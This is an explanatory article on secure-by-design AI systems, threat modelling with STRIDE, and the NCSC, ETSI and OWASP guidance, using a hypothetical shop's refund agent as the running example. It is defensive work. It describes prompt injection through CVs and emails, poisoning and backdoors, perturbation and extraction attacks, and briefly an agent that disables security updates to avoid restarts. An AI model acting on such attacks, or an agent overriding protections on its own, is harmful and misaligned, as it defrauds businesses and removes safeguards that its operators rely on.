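# Secure-by-design AI systems: threat modelling, layered defences and secure development lifecycles

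## What secure by design means for a machine-learning system

Secure by design means that the maker of a technology removes or contains security risks while designing a product, and takes responsibility for the outcome, instead of leaving customers to protect themselves with settings and later patches. The approach was developed for ordinary software, whose behaviour programmers write out as instructions. A machine-learning system also contains at least one model, whose behaviour comes from patterns that a training procedure found in data. Most of the older advice still applies to such a system, but some of it doesn't apply or needs to be adapted, which affects where defences have to be placed.

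For example, an imaginary online shop with 200,000 customers runs a support assistant on an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. The shop has fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on its own examples. The assistant reads the shop's help pages and customers' emails, looks up orders, and issues refunds of up to $100. Because it can take actions as well as produce text, it is an agent, which is a model connected to tools.

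### Where the idea comes from

The classic statement of how to design for security is half a century old. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), wrote for a time when many people shared one computer and not all of them had the right to see the same files. They treated security as a negative requirement: the designer has to prevent every unauthorised use, and can prove success only by showing that nobody overlooked a threat. No known method achieved that for a large system. So they fell back on eight principles, drawn from experience, that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious:

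- Economy of mechanism: keep the protective part small and simple enough for people to inspect line by line.
- Fail-safe defaults: refuse access unless a rule grants it. A mistake in a rule that grants access usually locks somebody out, and people notice. A mistake in a rule that forbids access lets somebody in, and often nobody does.
- Complete mediation: check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and shutdown.
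- Open design: let security depend on keys and passwords, which are easy to guard and change, and never on attackers' ignorance of how the mechanism works.
- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys, so that one accident or one deceived person cannot open the lock.
- Least privilege: give each program and each user only the access that the present job needs.
- Least common mechanism: share as little machinery as possible between users, because anything they share can carry information from one to another.
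- Psychological acceptability: make protection easy enough that people apply it correctly as a matter of routine.

Saltzer and Schroeder meant these principles more as warnings than as rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a closer look. According to Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, least privilege and separation of privilege became standard practice, while simplicity and complete mediation were not widely adopted. The two neglected principles are important for AI systems, as explained below.

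Microsoft made principles of this kind part of its routine product development. It launched its Trustworthy Computing initiative in January 2002, when malicious software was spreading to newly connected home computers. Product teams then went through "security pushes", concentrated periods of training, code review and testing. In July 2004, as Steve Lipner recalls in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, the company launched its Security Development Lifecycle. A secure development lifecycle attaches security tasks and release conditions to each stage of a product's life. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes a version whose tasks ran from requirements through design, coding, verification and release to support. A team from outside the product group carried out a Final Security Review before anything shipped.

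Lipner and Howard used "secure by design" for one of several aims, which was to build software whose architecture resists attack. Another aim, "secure by default", assumed that flaws would remain, so programs should run with the least privilege they need and keep rarely used features switched off. Their evidence that the process worked was encouraging but limited. Windows Server 2003 had fewer serious security bulletins after its release than Windows 2000, and its web server needed only one bulletin in two years. These are before-and-after comparisons of one company's own products, with small counts, and Lipner and Howard said it was too early for conclusive claims.

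Who should bear the burden of security became a prominent question in 2023. That April, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint guide with other American agencies and agencies from six other countries, followed in October by an expanded edition with 17 partners. The guide's three principles tell makers to take ownership of their customers' security outcomes, to embrace "radical transparency and accountability", and to lead from the top. In the version published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the agencies complain that makers have long relied on fixing flaws after the sale and on customers to apply the fixes at their own expense. They define a secure-by-design product as one that "reasonably protects" against attackers gaining access to devices, data and connected infrastructure. The word "reasonably" is important because the agencies expected such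 products to still have vulnerabilities.

The agencies also asked makers to eliminate whole classes of flaw by removing their causes. When researchers report a flaw in how a program handles input, the maker often repairs that one path through the code and leaves similar paths open. The agencies explicitly applied all of this guidance to makers of AI systems and models, but said that some practices might need modification. Flaws in a model's learned behaviour require substantial modification of these practices.

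### What there is to attack

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into three kinds, and the field still uses their positive counterparts. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read or use information, integrity means that only they can change it, and availability means that they can access it when they need it. At the shop, a leaked order history breaks confidentiality, a doctored help page breaks integrity, and a flood of requests that stops the assistant responding breaks availability. Saltzer and Schroeder also counted unauthorised use of a proprietary program as a breach of confidentiality, which covers a copied model. They pointed out that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user, who at the shop could be any customer with an email account.

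Following one email shows the parts of the system. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The shop's code receives the message through an API (application programming interface), a defined way for one program to send requests to another. The code searches the retrieval store, an indexed collection of help pages, for passages about breakages. It then assembles a prompt from the system prompt (the shop's standing instructions to the assistant), the help passages and the email, in that order. The model, which consists of its weights and the software that runs them, continues this text, and its output includes a request to use a tool, the order lookup. The code performs the lookup, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. This time the model requests a refund of $38, and the code passes that request to the payment system. The whole sequence also depends on the training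 data, made up of examples from the original developer and the shop, which shaped the weights before any customer wrote in.

Each of these parts is an asset, meaning something an attacker would want to steal, change or disable. *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published with CISA and other agencies in November 2023, adds some that are easy to forget, such as logs, prompts, user feedback and the organisation's own notes on how the model fails. The attack surface is every point where an attacker can put something into the system or take something out. It includes the shop's inbox and the website from which the shop downloaded the model. A trust boundary is a line that data or requests cross when they pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. The kettle email crosses one when it enters the prompt. A threat model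 is a structured account of the assets, the possible attackers, their routes and the planned defences. Checklists such as STRIDE, a list of six threat types, help in drawing one up.

The blast radius of a component is everything that an attacker can reach or damage after taking it over. A rough estimate for the refund tool is $20 million, which is one maximum refund on each of 200,000 accounts. The $100 cap limits each refund but not the total, a gap that a designer wants to find before the system is built. A sandbox reduces the blast radius by running a program in a restricted environment meant to keep it from affecting anything outside. Defence in depth combines several different controls so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm.

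### What changes when behaviour is learned

In ordinary software, code determines what the program does and data is the material it works on. Training blurs that division because, as the NCSC guidelines put it, "training data defines system behaviour". In an attack called data poisoning, someone adds malicious examples to the shop's fine-tuning set and so changes what the assistant does without touching its code. Microsoft (2026) gives an imaginary case in which an attacker poisons a model that verifies identities until it accepts a picture of a raccoon wearing a monocle, and the picture then works as a skeleton key. Microsoft concludes that training data and weights need protection equivalent to that of source code. The conclusion is sound, but equivalent protection is harder to provide. A reviewer can read a changed line of code and ask what it is for. A few dozen bad examples may not stand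 out among thousands of ordinary support emails, and a person cannot read the resulting weights at all.

Instructions and data also get mixed up while the system is running. This resembles SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. An attacker types a fragment of SQL, the language of database commands, into a web form, and a poorly written program passes it to the database, which runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so the database can never treat the input as a command. They eliminate a whole class of flaw, as called for in the 2023 joint guide.

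Language models offer no such separation. A model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The system prompt, the help page and the customer's email all arrive in that sequence. Prompt injection is text supplied as data that the model follows as an instruction. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argued in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that it may never have a complete remedy because models lack this separation. In his example, a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV that tells the model to approve the candidate for interview. At the shop, the last line of the kettle email might tell the assistant to refund $100 on another purchase.

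David C suggests treating the model as a confused deputy, a component that outsiders can trick into using its privileges on their behalf, and one that remains confusable whatever the designer does. The designer should then ask what the worst outcome would be if an attacker controlled the assistant's tools directly. The argument rests on how current models work and does not prove that all possible models share the weakness, and David C hedges it accordingly. Researchers have techniques that make injection harder, but on his account none of them makes a model separate commands from input as firmly as a database does.

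Outputs also vary. The software that runs a language model commonly picks each token partly at random, in proportion to the probabilities that the model assigns, so the same email can get different replies. This makes testing less reliable. Suppose a malicious email succeeds in one attempt out of 100, and that attempts are independent. A tester who tries it 20 times will see no successes with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, and may well report that the assistant resisted the attack. An attacker who sends it 500 times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is over 99%. A clean test result for a learned component is therefore only evidence that the attack's success rate is low, and an attacker who can retry many times may still succeed at a low rate.

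A model is also harder to repair than ordinary code. If a tester finds a fault in the shop's refund code, a programmer can correct the faulty lines and add a test that would catch the fault if it returned. If a tester finds a sentence that gets the model to grant an improper refund, there are no faulty lines to correct. The shop can block the sentence, but David C warns against such filters because an attacker can rephrase it in endless ways. The shop can also train the model further on the sentence, but paraphrases may still work, and replies unrelated to refunds may change. The NCSC guidelines advise developers to treat major updates like new versions, since a change to data, model or prompt can change behaviour.

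Eliminating this class of flaw from the model itself is mostly out of reach at present, so designers have to rely more on the other half of the tradition, which is to assume that the flaw is there and limit what it can do. The two neglected principles of 1975 apply here. Nobody can inspect billions of weights line by line, so the model cannot be the mechanism that protects the refunds. A short piece of ordinary code can, provided that every refund has to pass through it and that it checks the order, the customer and the amount independently of the model.

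Microsoft calls AI threats "fundamentally different" and says AI systems collapse the trust boundaries on which conventional software relies. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national agencies lean the other way, saying that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems and that organisations should secure them within their existing frameworks. The disagreement narrows when one looks at particular failures. The agencies describe a hypothetical agent that sorts support tickets and looks up accounts. An attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component, the agent keeps relying on stored permission checks, and the attacker moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Hardly any of this depends on learned behaviour, and Saltzer and Schroeder had already warned designers to be sceptical of remembered permission checks.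 The model adds new weaknesses, but how much damage they do depends on old weaknesses in the surrounding software. The agencies recommend agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, so by their standard the shop should at least hesitate to use its refund tool.

### Attackers and accidents

Security deals with harm that somebody causes on purpose, while safety covers harm from any cause. If the assistant misreads the returns policy and pays out $80 that the shop did not owe, that is a failure of safety or plain reliability. If a customer's email manipulates it into making the same payment, that is a failure of security. The loss is the same, but the shop has to estimate the two risks differently. It can measure how often the assistant makes mistakes on ordinary emails. But an attacker searches for the rare wording that works and then uses it repeatedly, so a low error rate in normal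 use is weak evidence of security.

Saltzer and Schroeder discussed systems whose features could stop accidents but not a determined user, and they considered such systems to have no security. A system-prompt instruction that the assistant must never give a refund without a photograph of the damage belongs in the same category. It is worth having because it will prevent many mistakes, but it shouldn't count as a barrier against a determined user.

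The two fields still overlap. The $100 cap limits both careless and fraudulent refunds. The NCSC guidelines call cyber security a necessary precondition for the safety of AI systems, but leave tests of safety and fairness outside their scope. Security is not sufficient for safety, because an assistant that no outsider can manipulate may still give customers bad advice. Some cases are hard to assign to either field. The 2026 guidance on agents describes one that has the job of maximising a system's running time and disables security updates to avoid restarts. No attacker is involved, but the system becomes more vulnerable to attack.

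### From the 2023 guidelines to a European standard

The NCSC guidelines of November 2023, endorsed by 23 public bodies, applied the joint guide's idea of responsibility to AI. Under the guidelines, the provider of an AI component should take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain, because those users, including firms that build on somebody else's model, seldom have the visibility or expertise to judge the risks. Where the provider cannot remove a risk, it should tell users what they are accepting and how to use the component securely. The 17 recommendations are non-binding and phrased as descriptions of a well-run organisation. They are grouped into four stages: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance.

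The UK government consulted on a voluntary code of practice for AI cyber security. According to Cadzow, in *Polish presidency AI workshop*, that consultation became the basis of a technical specification from ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. ETSI published the specification in April 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* counted 72 trackable items in it. In December 2025 it became a full European standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse the standard and withdraw conflicting ones. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, by the trade association techUK, names the 2023 guidelines and the British code as the standard's two foundations. Several of the standard's headings repeat those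 of the guidelines almost word for word.

The standard arranges 13 principles in five phases and, for nearly all of them, names the parties with primary responsibility.

| Phase | Principle | Primarily for |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of AI security threats and risks | Developers, system operators, data custodians |
| | 2. Design for security as well as functionality and performance | Developers, system operators |
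| | 3. Evaluate the threats and manage the risks | Developers, system operators |
| | 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, system operators |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect the assets | Developers, system operators, data custodians |
| | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, system operators |
| | 7. Secure the supply chain | Developers, system operators, data custodians |
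| | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers |
| | 9. Conduct appropriate testing and evaluation | Developers, system operators |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | None named; most duties fall on system operators |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Maintain security updates, patches and mitigations | Developers, system operators |
| | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | Developers, system operators |
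| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Developers, system operators |

The fifth phase is the clearest addition to the 2023 structure, in which the agencies mentioned decommissioning only briefly, under technical debt.

ETSI defines five stakeholder roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators embed it in their own infrastructure and maintain it. Data custodians control permissions for the data and look after its integrity. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system. Affected entities are people and technologies that the system affects only indirectly, though the wording of that definition is muddled. One organisation can hold several roles. The shop is a developer because it fine-tuned a model, a system operator because it runs the result, and a data custodian because it controls the order records and emails. It therefore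 has three sets of duties, even if it thinks of itself as a customer of AI. The developer of the original open-weight model also counts as a developer, but ETSI concedes that some developer provisions are less applicable to systems involving open-source models, so the shop has more to check on its own.

ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Developers shall document where public training data came from, because poisoned data is likely to be discovered after training, "if at all". They should also record the web address and the time of collection. Developers and system operators shall give the AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, which is the half-century-old principle of least privilege. ETSI also states that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after an organisation has applied its controls.

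ETSI's introduction lists indirect prompt injection, in which malicious instructions arrive in content such as a web page or an email, among the risks that set AI apart from traditional software, but none of the provisions under the 13 principles mentions it. The rule on permissions limits the damage, and a general requirement to withstand adversarial attacks presumably covers the rest. Even so, an operator could work through every provision without considering that a customer's email might contain malicious instructions. The standard does require developers and system operators to analyse the threats to their own systems, but it does not prescribe a method.

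## Building a threat model step by step

The most widely known method of threat modelling is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft for ordinary software. Analysts draw the system as a diagram, mark where trust changes, and go through the parts with a list of six kinds of threat:

- Spoofing: pretending to be another person or program.
- Tampering: changing data or code without permission.
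- Repudiation: denying an action when nobody can prove who took it.
- Information disclosure: letting information reach people who should not see it.
- Denial of service: making the system unavailable or too slow to use.
- Elevation of privilege: gaining powers beyond those the designer granted.

The shop can do all of this on a whiteboard before anyone writes code, when dropping a feature costs almost nothing.

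The shop should settle the scope before drawing anything. Adam Shostack, who wrote a standard textbook on threat modelling, points out in the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning* that some people use the phrase for threats to a machine-learning system and others for threats from one. The shop is concerned with the first kind, attacks on its assistant. The model's origin also affects the scope. Jaal and Bahsi, in *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, distinguish an outside service that a company reaches through an API, a ready-made or customised model that it installs, and one that it develops entirely in-house. The shop customised somebody else's model, so its diagram has to include the download and the fine-tuning but cannot include the original training, which the shop never saw.

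### Drawing the data flows

A data-flow diagram has four kinds of element. External entities are people and systems outside the designer's control, and processes are running programs. Data stores hold information at rest, and data flows are the arrows along which information moves. The table groups the shop's parts by kind and lists the threats that STRIDE pairs with each kind.

| Element | At the shop | Threats to check |
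|---|---|---|
| External entity | Customers, support staff, the model's publisher, the payment company | Spoofing, repudiation |
| Process | Assistant code, model server, fine-tuning job, order lookup, refund tool | All six |
| Data store | Help-page index, fine-tuning examples, model files, order database, logs | Tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service |
| Data flow | Emails, prompts, model outputs, refund requests, training examples, downloaded weights and others | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |

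Because of this pairing, a careless choice of symbol can hide a threat. Jaal and Bahsi found earlier studies that drew a machine-learning model as an external entity. An analyst who follows such a diagram checks the model for spoofing and repudiation but misses theft and tampering. In their own case study of a remote patient-monitoring system, they drew the registry of trained models as a data store because it answers requests much as a database does. The shop's model needs two symbols, a data store for the weight files and a process for the server that loads them and produces text.

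### Marking the trust boundaries

Designers often draw a trust boundary wherever control changes hands. The shop has one between the customers and the inbox, one between the publisher's website and the shop's computers, and one in front of the payment company. Jaal and Bahsi also drew boundaries inside the organisation. They separated data preparation from model development because different teams may handle the labelled data and because attackers are particularly interested in it.

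*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's guidance for its own product teams, is stricter. It includes training data and the computers that hold it in every threat model, and tells teams to assume that an attacker has already compromised both the data and its supplier. In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack was puzzled that Microsoft presented this as a new way of looking at trust boundaries. He argued that a complete diagram would include the sources of training data anyway. He is right in principle, but a team that fine-tuned its model months ago can easily leave the fine-tuning off a diagram of the live service.

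Where the boundaries are drawn also determines how much work follows. Jaal and Bahsi skip any element that exchanges nothing across a boundary, on the assumption that everything on the same side is safe. That assumption fails at the shop if the boundaries follow ownership. The shop owns the assistant code, the model server and the refund tool, so all three end up on the same side. Nobody then examines the refund request that passes between them, even though a customer's email may have shaped it.

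The remedy is to draw a separate boundary around the model server and treat its output as if the customer had written it. This boundary shows the confused deputy problem on the diagram, and is probably the most important difference between the shop's threat model and that of an ordinary website.

### Listing assets and attackers

With the diagram in place, the analysts go through its elements and ask what somebody would want to steal, change or disable. The refund tool's credentials rank near the top because of the $20 million behind them, as do the order records of 200,000 customers. Other assets need less protection. Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, a security practitioner's account of modelling a small system that recognises huskies in photographs, accepts the risk of model theft because only a file size limit had kept the author from publishing the model.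 The shop can also accept the theft of its base model, which is already public, but it should protect the fine-tuned weights because they may retain details from customers' emails.

An attacker's description should say what the person knows and what the person can touch. "A hacker" is too vague to help anyone choose a control. The shop has at least four to consider:

- A dishonest customer can send emails and read the replies, but sees neither the system prompt nor the code.
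- A support employee can edit help pages and label training examples, and knows which claims the shop usually accepts.
- Somebody who has taken over the publisher's account can change the model before the shop downloads it, without knowing that the shop exists.
- A competitor can open accounts and ask thousands of questions in order to imitate the assistant.

Because the base model is public, the dishonest customer can test emails on their own copy and send the shop only the ones that worked. Marshall and colleagues warn that when attacks transfer between models in this way, the probing may leave no visible traffic. The shop should therefore assume that its attackers have a close copy of the model, and not count on a burst of failed attempts as a warning.

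### Applying STRIDE to each element

The refund tool is a process, so all six threats apply to it. Another program on the shop's network could call it while posing as the assistant (spoofing). An administrator could raise the cap from $100 to $10,000 (tampering). If the tool keeps no record of the email behind each payment, a customer can deny having asked for the refund (repudiation). Its error messages might confirm that a stranger's order exists (information disclosure), and a flood of requests could block genuine refunds (denial of service). Elevation of privilege is the most serious threat. Customers are only allowed to request refunds, but an instruction hidden in an email might let them order one.

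This method takes time. If the finished diagram has 20 arrows, the shop has 34 elements and 118 combinations of element and threat to consider: 8 for the entities, 30 for the processes, 20 for the stores and 60 for the flows. Software can generate such lists. A Microsoft tool proposed 96 threats for the husky recogniser. Embrace The Red reports that engineers commonly complain about the noise, but also that the tool raises issues people forget. A lighter variant, STRIDE-per-interaction, covers only the flows that cross a boundary and suits larger systems.

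After merging duplicates and dropping trivial cases, the shop might keep the following 14 threats.

| Part | Threat | STRIDE | Entry point | Effect | Candidate control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Poisoned examples | Tampering | Customer emails that the shop reuses for fine-tuning | Assistant approves any claim containing a chosen phrase | Record each example's origin; review before training |
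| Data | Flipped labels | Tampering | Staff account that marks past refunds as justified or not | Assistant learns to accept bad claims | Second person rechecks a sample |
| Data | Doctored help page | Tampering | Editing account for the help pages | Assistant states a false returns policy | Approval and version history for edits |
| Data | Lookup of a stranger's order | Information disclosure | Email quoting another customer's order number | Leak of address and purchases | Lookup code returns only the verified customer's orders |
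| Data | Memorised details | Information disclosure | Repeated questions to the assistant | Replies contain text from old emails | Remove personal details before fine-tuning |
| Model | Backdoored base model | Tampering | Publisher's download site | Normal behaviour until a trigger appears | Fix the version; verify its source; test in isolation |
| Model | Swapped weights | Tampering | Write access to the model files | Attacker's model answers customers | Server loads only signed files |
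| Model | Untraceable update | Repudiation | Shared administrator account | Nobody can show who changed the model | Individual accounts; logs that users cannot edit |
| Model | Stolen weights | Information disclosure | Read access to the model files | Attacker holds the fine-tuned model | Restrict and log every read |
| API | Copying by questions | Information disclosure | Thousands of ordinary queries | Competitor trains an imitation | Limits per account |
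| API | Forged sender | Spoofing | Email with another person's address | Attacker acts on that person's orders | Login before any order action |
| API | Injected instruction | Elevation of privilege | Text inside a customer's email | Improper refund | Ordinary code checks order, customer and amount |
| API | Flood of long emails | Denial of service | Inbox | Slow replies and a large computing bill | Limits on length and rate |
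| API | Adjusted claim | Disputed | Many near-identical emails or photographs | Model misjudges an invalid claim as valid | Evidence from outside the model; alerts on near-duplicates |

Half of these threats could appear in the threat model of an ordinary web shop: the doctored page, the stranger's order, the swapped and stolen files, the untraceable update, the forged sender and the flood. The proportion was similar in the patient-monitoring system, where Jaal and Bahsi identified 18 threats to the machine-learning parts and classed ten as conventional and eight as adversarial, meaning aimed at the model, its algorithms or its data.

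Attackers also use conventional attacks to set up adversarial ones. For example, an attacker who wants to copy a model by querying it may first have to bypass an access limit. A team that assigns web security to one group and model robustness to another can miss such combinations.

There is little evidence that Jaal and Bahsi found the right 18 threats. They surveyed four experts from their own professional networks, who agreed that the threats were relevant, but this is a weak test of whether the list is complete. The experts also named omissions, including dishonest insiders, privilege escalation and backdoors.

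### Threats that STRIDE does not suggest by itself

The last row of the table, where the STRIDE category is marked as disputed, shows a limit of the method. Suppose the shop asks for a photograph of broken goods and uses a model to judge whether it shows damage. A customer photographs an intact kettle, then tries slight changes to the pixels until the model reports a crack that no person can see. This is a perturbation attack, in which small changes to an input cause an error.

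An analyst who has never heard of perturbation attacks can go through the STRIDE list for that customer and truthfully report that nothing is wrong. The customer uses the right name and has permission to send photographs, nobody intercepts the message, and the shop's files stay as they were. Shostack wrote in 2020 that he would not generally expect a STRIDE analysis to uncover perturbation attacks unless the analysts had special training.

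Shostack made the remark while criticising a Microsoft example in which noise added to an X-ray turns a normal scan into an abnormal one. Microsoft said the attack needed no special privileges. Shostack sketched the hospital's system and disagreed. To put the altered image back, the attacker needs permission to write to the store of clinical images, so the attack also involves ordinary tampering. At the shop, the attacker supplies the photograph and doesn't need to break in anywhere. The mathematics of the attack is the same in both places, but access control can stop it only at the hospital. This difference is easy to miss without a diagram showing the attacker's position in the system.

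Even people who know about perturbation disagree on which STRIDE category it belongs in. Marshall and colleagues compare the targeted form to remote elevation of privilege, because the attacker now controls the model's answer, and the random form to denial of service. Jaal and Bahsi file it under tampering with the query. Embrace The Red had trouble placing it and chose spoofing, then labelled it tampering in the detailed list. Essentially one attack has therefore been placed in four of the six categories. The choice matters little in practice, because the control is the same under any of them. But the confusion suggests that these analysts already knew about the attack and then looked for a category to put it in, rather than discovering it through the checklist.

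Microsoft's guidance lists attacks on machine learning and gives mitigations, a severity rating and the closest parallel in traditional security for each, so that security engineers can use it without becoming data scientists. It also provides questions for a security review, such as "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?"

Shostack worried that a long list of review questions would encourage teams to leave threat modelling until just before release. He suggested asking early on what the team "will" do, rather than "would" do, to bring in each new source of data. If the team considers this at the design stage, it can still build a record of where each training example came from. That record may be impossible to reconstruct after fine-tuning.

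### Three adapted methods

Other researchers have built machine-learning knowledge into the procedure itself. STRIDE-AI, published in 2022, starts from assets and the ways they can fail. It borrows failure mode and effects analysis, which spread from military engineering to aerospace and car manufacturing. Each asset's owner writes down what the asset is supposed to do and what it depends on. The team then lists the defects that could prevent it from doing so, with their causes and effects, and a security analyst maps each defect to a STRIDE threat. To make the mapping work, the method redefines the security properties behind the six letters. Availability, for instance, means that a model responds and that its outputs still serve their intended purpose.

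In the method's worked example, this attention to function exposes a weakness in how a solar-energy company trains a model to predict equipment failures from sensor readings. Devices at the power stations sign each reading, so an attacker cannot insert invented ones. However, the company adds the labels later, on its own platform, and the signature does not cover them. An attacker with access to that platform can change the labels and reverse what the model learns, without altering any readings. The shop's fine-tuning examples have the same weakness, because checking that an email is genuine does not verify the employee's later note that the refund was justified.

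Jaal and Bahsi consider failure analysis complex for IT and security staff with no background in safety engineering, and they find it unclear how STRIDE-AI's threats relate to its system diagram.

Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss (2024), in *ADMIn*, object that a method centred on assets suits the developers of AI software better than the organisations that buy it. Their alternative starts from known attacks. ADMIn stands for attacks on dataset, model and input, and the method groups nine kinds of attack from the research literature under those headings, including data poisoning, model extraction and prompt injection. The analyst takes a standard diagram of how developers build AI software, deletes the stages that the product did not use, adds any that are missing, and attaches the relevant attacks to each stage. As an optional fifth step, the analyst maps the results to STRIDE.

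Kumar and colleagues tried this on two products with help from the products' developers. One was an app that identifies New Zealand's plants and animals from photographs. Its code and data were already public, which removed the threat of theft, but an attacker could still poison the public collection of observations that supplied its training images. The other product, which detects potholes, had private training data, and they found that someone could steal it.

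The pothole case also shows how easily a threat can be left out of a model. Data could have been intercepted, but the developers trusted their cloud provider and dismissed the threat as not relevant. A threat model should record that decision as an accepted risk. The claim that ADMIn suits buyers remains untested, since in both cases the developers were present to explain how they had built the product.

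The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a small American research group, starts from the system's design. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) divides a generic system into nine components, from raw data in the world to outputs, and describes 78 risks. Many of these need no attacker. In looping, for example, a model's output returns as its own training data. The shop would create this risk by fine-tuning the assistant on old conversations that contain the assistant's own mistakes. STRIDE would not cover it, since nobody has spoofed or tampered with anything. McGraw and colleagues include such flaws because they hold that an unreliable and fragile system cannot be secure. In January 2024 the institute published a separate analysis for large language models, which adapts the original 78 risks.

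Shostack reviewed the 2020 analysis in *Threat Model Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog and thought it important but hard to use in a meeting. Some of the risks it lists overlap, such as data confidentiality and data storage, and it mixes different kinds of risk, listing an attacker's action alongside a legal consequence. He called it "an analysis, rather than an analytic tool", and said it was more like a library than a checklist.

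The three methods give different results on the shop's fine-tuning examples. STRIDE-AI leads to the flipped labels because it requires someone to state what a label is for. ADMIn is a faster way to find data poisoning, because the analyst looks it up, but the analyst might not examine flipped labels as a special case of it. The Berryville analysis adds the feedback loop.

The shop is too small to run all three. It could reasonably keep the STRIDE diagram, use ADMIn's nine attacks as extra prompts, and reserve the failure questions for the two or three assets whose corruption would do the most harm. But an attack list goes out of date quickly. ADMIn covers prompt injection by users who get around a chatbot's filters, and its taxonomy has no entry for an agent that misuses its tools.

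### What the catalogues add

Public catalogues help with the ageing problem because their maintainers keep adding attacks. Four are especially relevant to the shop.

| Catalogue | Edition | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Release of May 2026 | 16 tactics, about 101 techniques, 57 case studies |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Revised in March 2025 | Taxonomy and glossary of attacks and mitigations |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | August 2026 | Ten ranked risks |
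| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | December 2025 | Ten risks of autonomous agents |

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS as a counterpart to ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. A tactic is an attacker's goal, such as gaining access to a model, and a technique is a way to achieve it. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* gives a total of about 170 techniques and sub-techniques for May. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 112 techniques and sub-techniques and 33 case studies for September 2025. MITRE has since moved to monthly releases (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*), so the present totals are probably higher.

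The case studies show how threats from separate rows of a threat table can combine. In a 2020 exercise, Microsoft's testers queried an internal model that granted requests for cloud resources until they could build a working copy. They looked for inputs that the copy mishandled, then used those inputs to make the original approve requests it should have refused. At the shop, this attack would combine the rows "copying by questions" and "adjusted claim". The shop's attackers could skip most of the copying because they can download the base model.

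The 57 case studies include exercises like this one as well as crimes. ATLAS labels each technique with its level of evidence, and "feasible" means the technique has worked in a research setting. A small company can use that label to rank laboratory attacks lower on its list.

The taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, is more useful for vocabulary. It classifies attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Teams can use it to check that they mean the same thing by "poisoning" or "extraction". They should say which edition they follow, because ETSI still cites the 2023 edition.

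OWASP, a community of security practitioners, publishes short ranked lists of security risks. Its 2026 list for language models, as given in SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, puts prompt injection first, followed by leaks of sensitive information, excessive agency, supply-chain risks, poisoned data or models, and unbounded consumption of computing resources. The last four, in order, are misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in the vector search that finds passages for the model, and improper output handling. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the categories are the same as in the previous edition, but eight have changed position and one has been renamed.

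For this edition, OWASP (2026) tested its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents. This is better evidence than opinion alone, but incident records over-represent attacks that victims notice and report, and they omit undetected thefts of model weights. OWASP (2025) drew on more than 100 contributors for the companion list on agents.

Checking the shop's 14 threats against the language-model list reveals two gaps. "Hidden context exposure" covers material that the model sees but users should not, such as the system prompt. The shop's table has no row for a customer who persuades the assistant to reveal it. OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover this material and to keep passwords out of it. The table also has no row for "Improper output handling", such as a reply containing program code that runs when an employee opens it in a web browser.

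A third item, excessive agency, means that an agent has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. The shop may respond by changing the design so that the assistant only proposes refunds and an employee approves them.

Catalogues are good for finding such omissions, but they cannot replace the diagram, because no general list would show how much this shop could lose through its refund tool.

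### When to redo the model

A threat model describes one version of a system. ETSI defines threat modelling as part of design and development, but its third principle extends the work beyond launch. It requires developers and system operators to address the risks from new or updated settings or configuration options at any stage of the system's life. This is demanding for AI systems because a single setting can open a new route for attackers without any change to the code.

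Suppose the shop launches with text only and later switches on image input, which its model already supports. The analysts add an arrow for photographs to the diagram, with 3 combinations to check. The assistant code and the model server both handle a new kind of data, so the analysts recheck all six threats for each, which adds 12. The logs now hold pictures of customers' homes and need another 4 checks. The total is 19 checks, compared with 118 for the original threat model.

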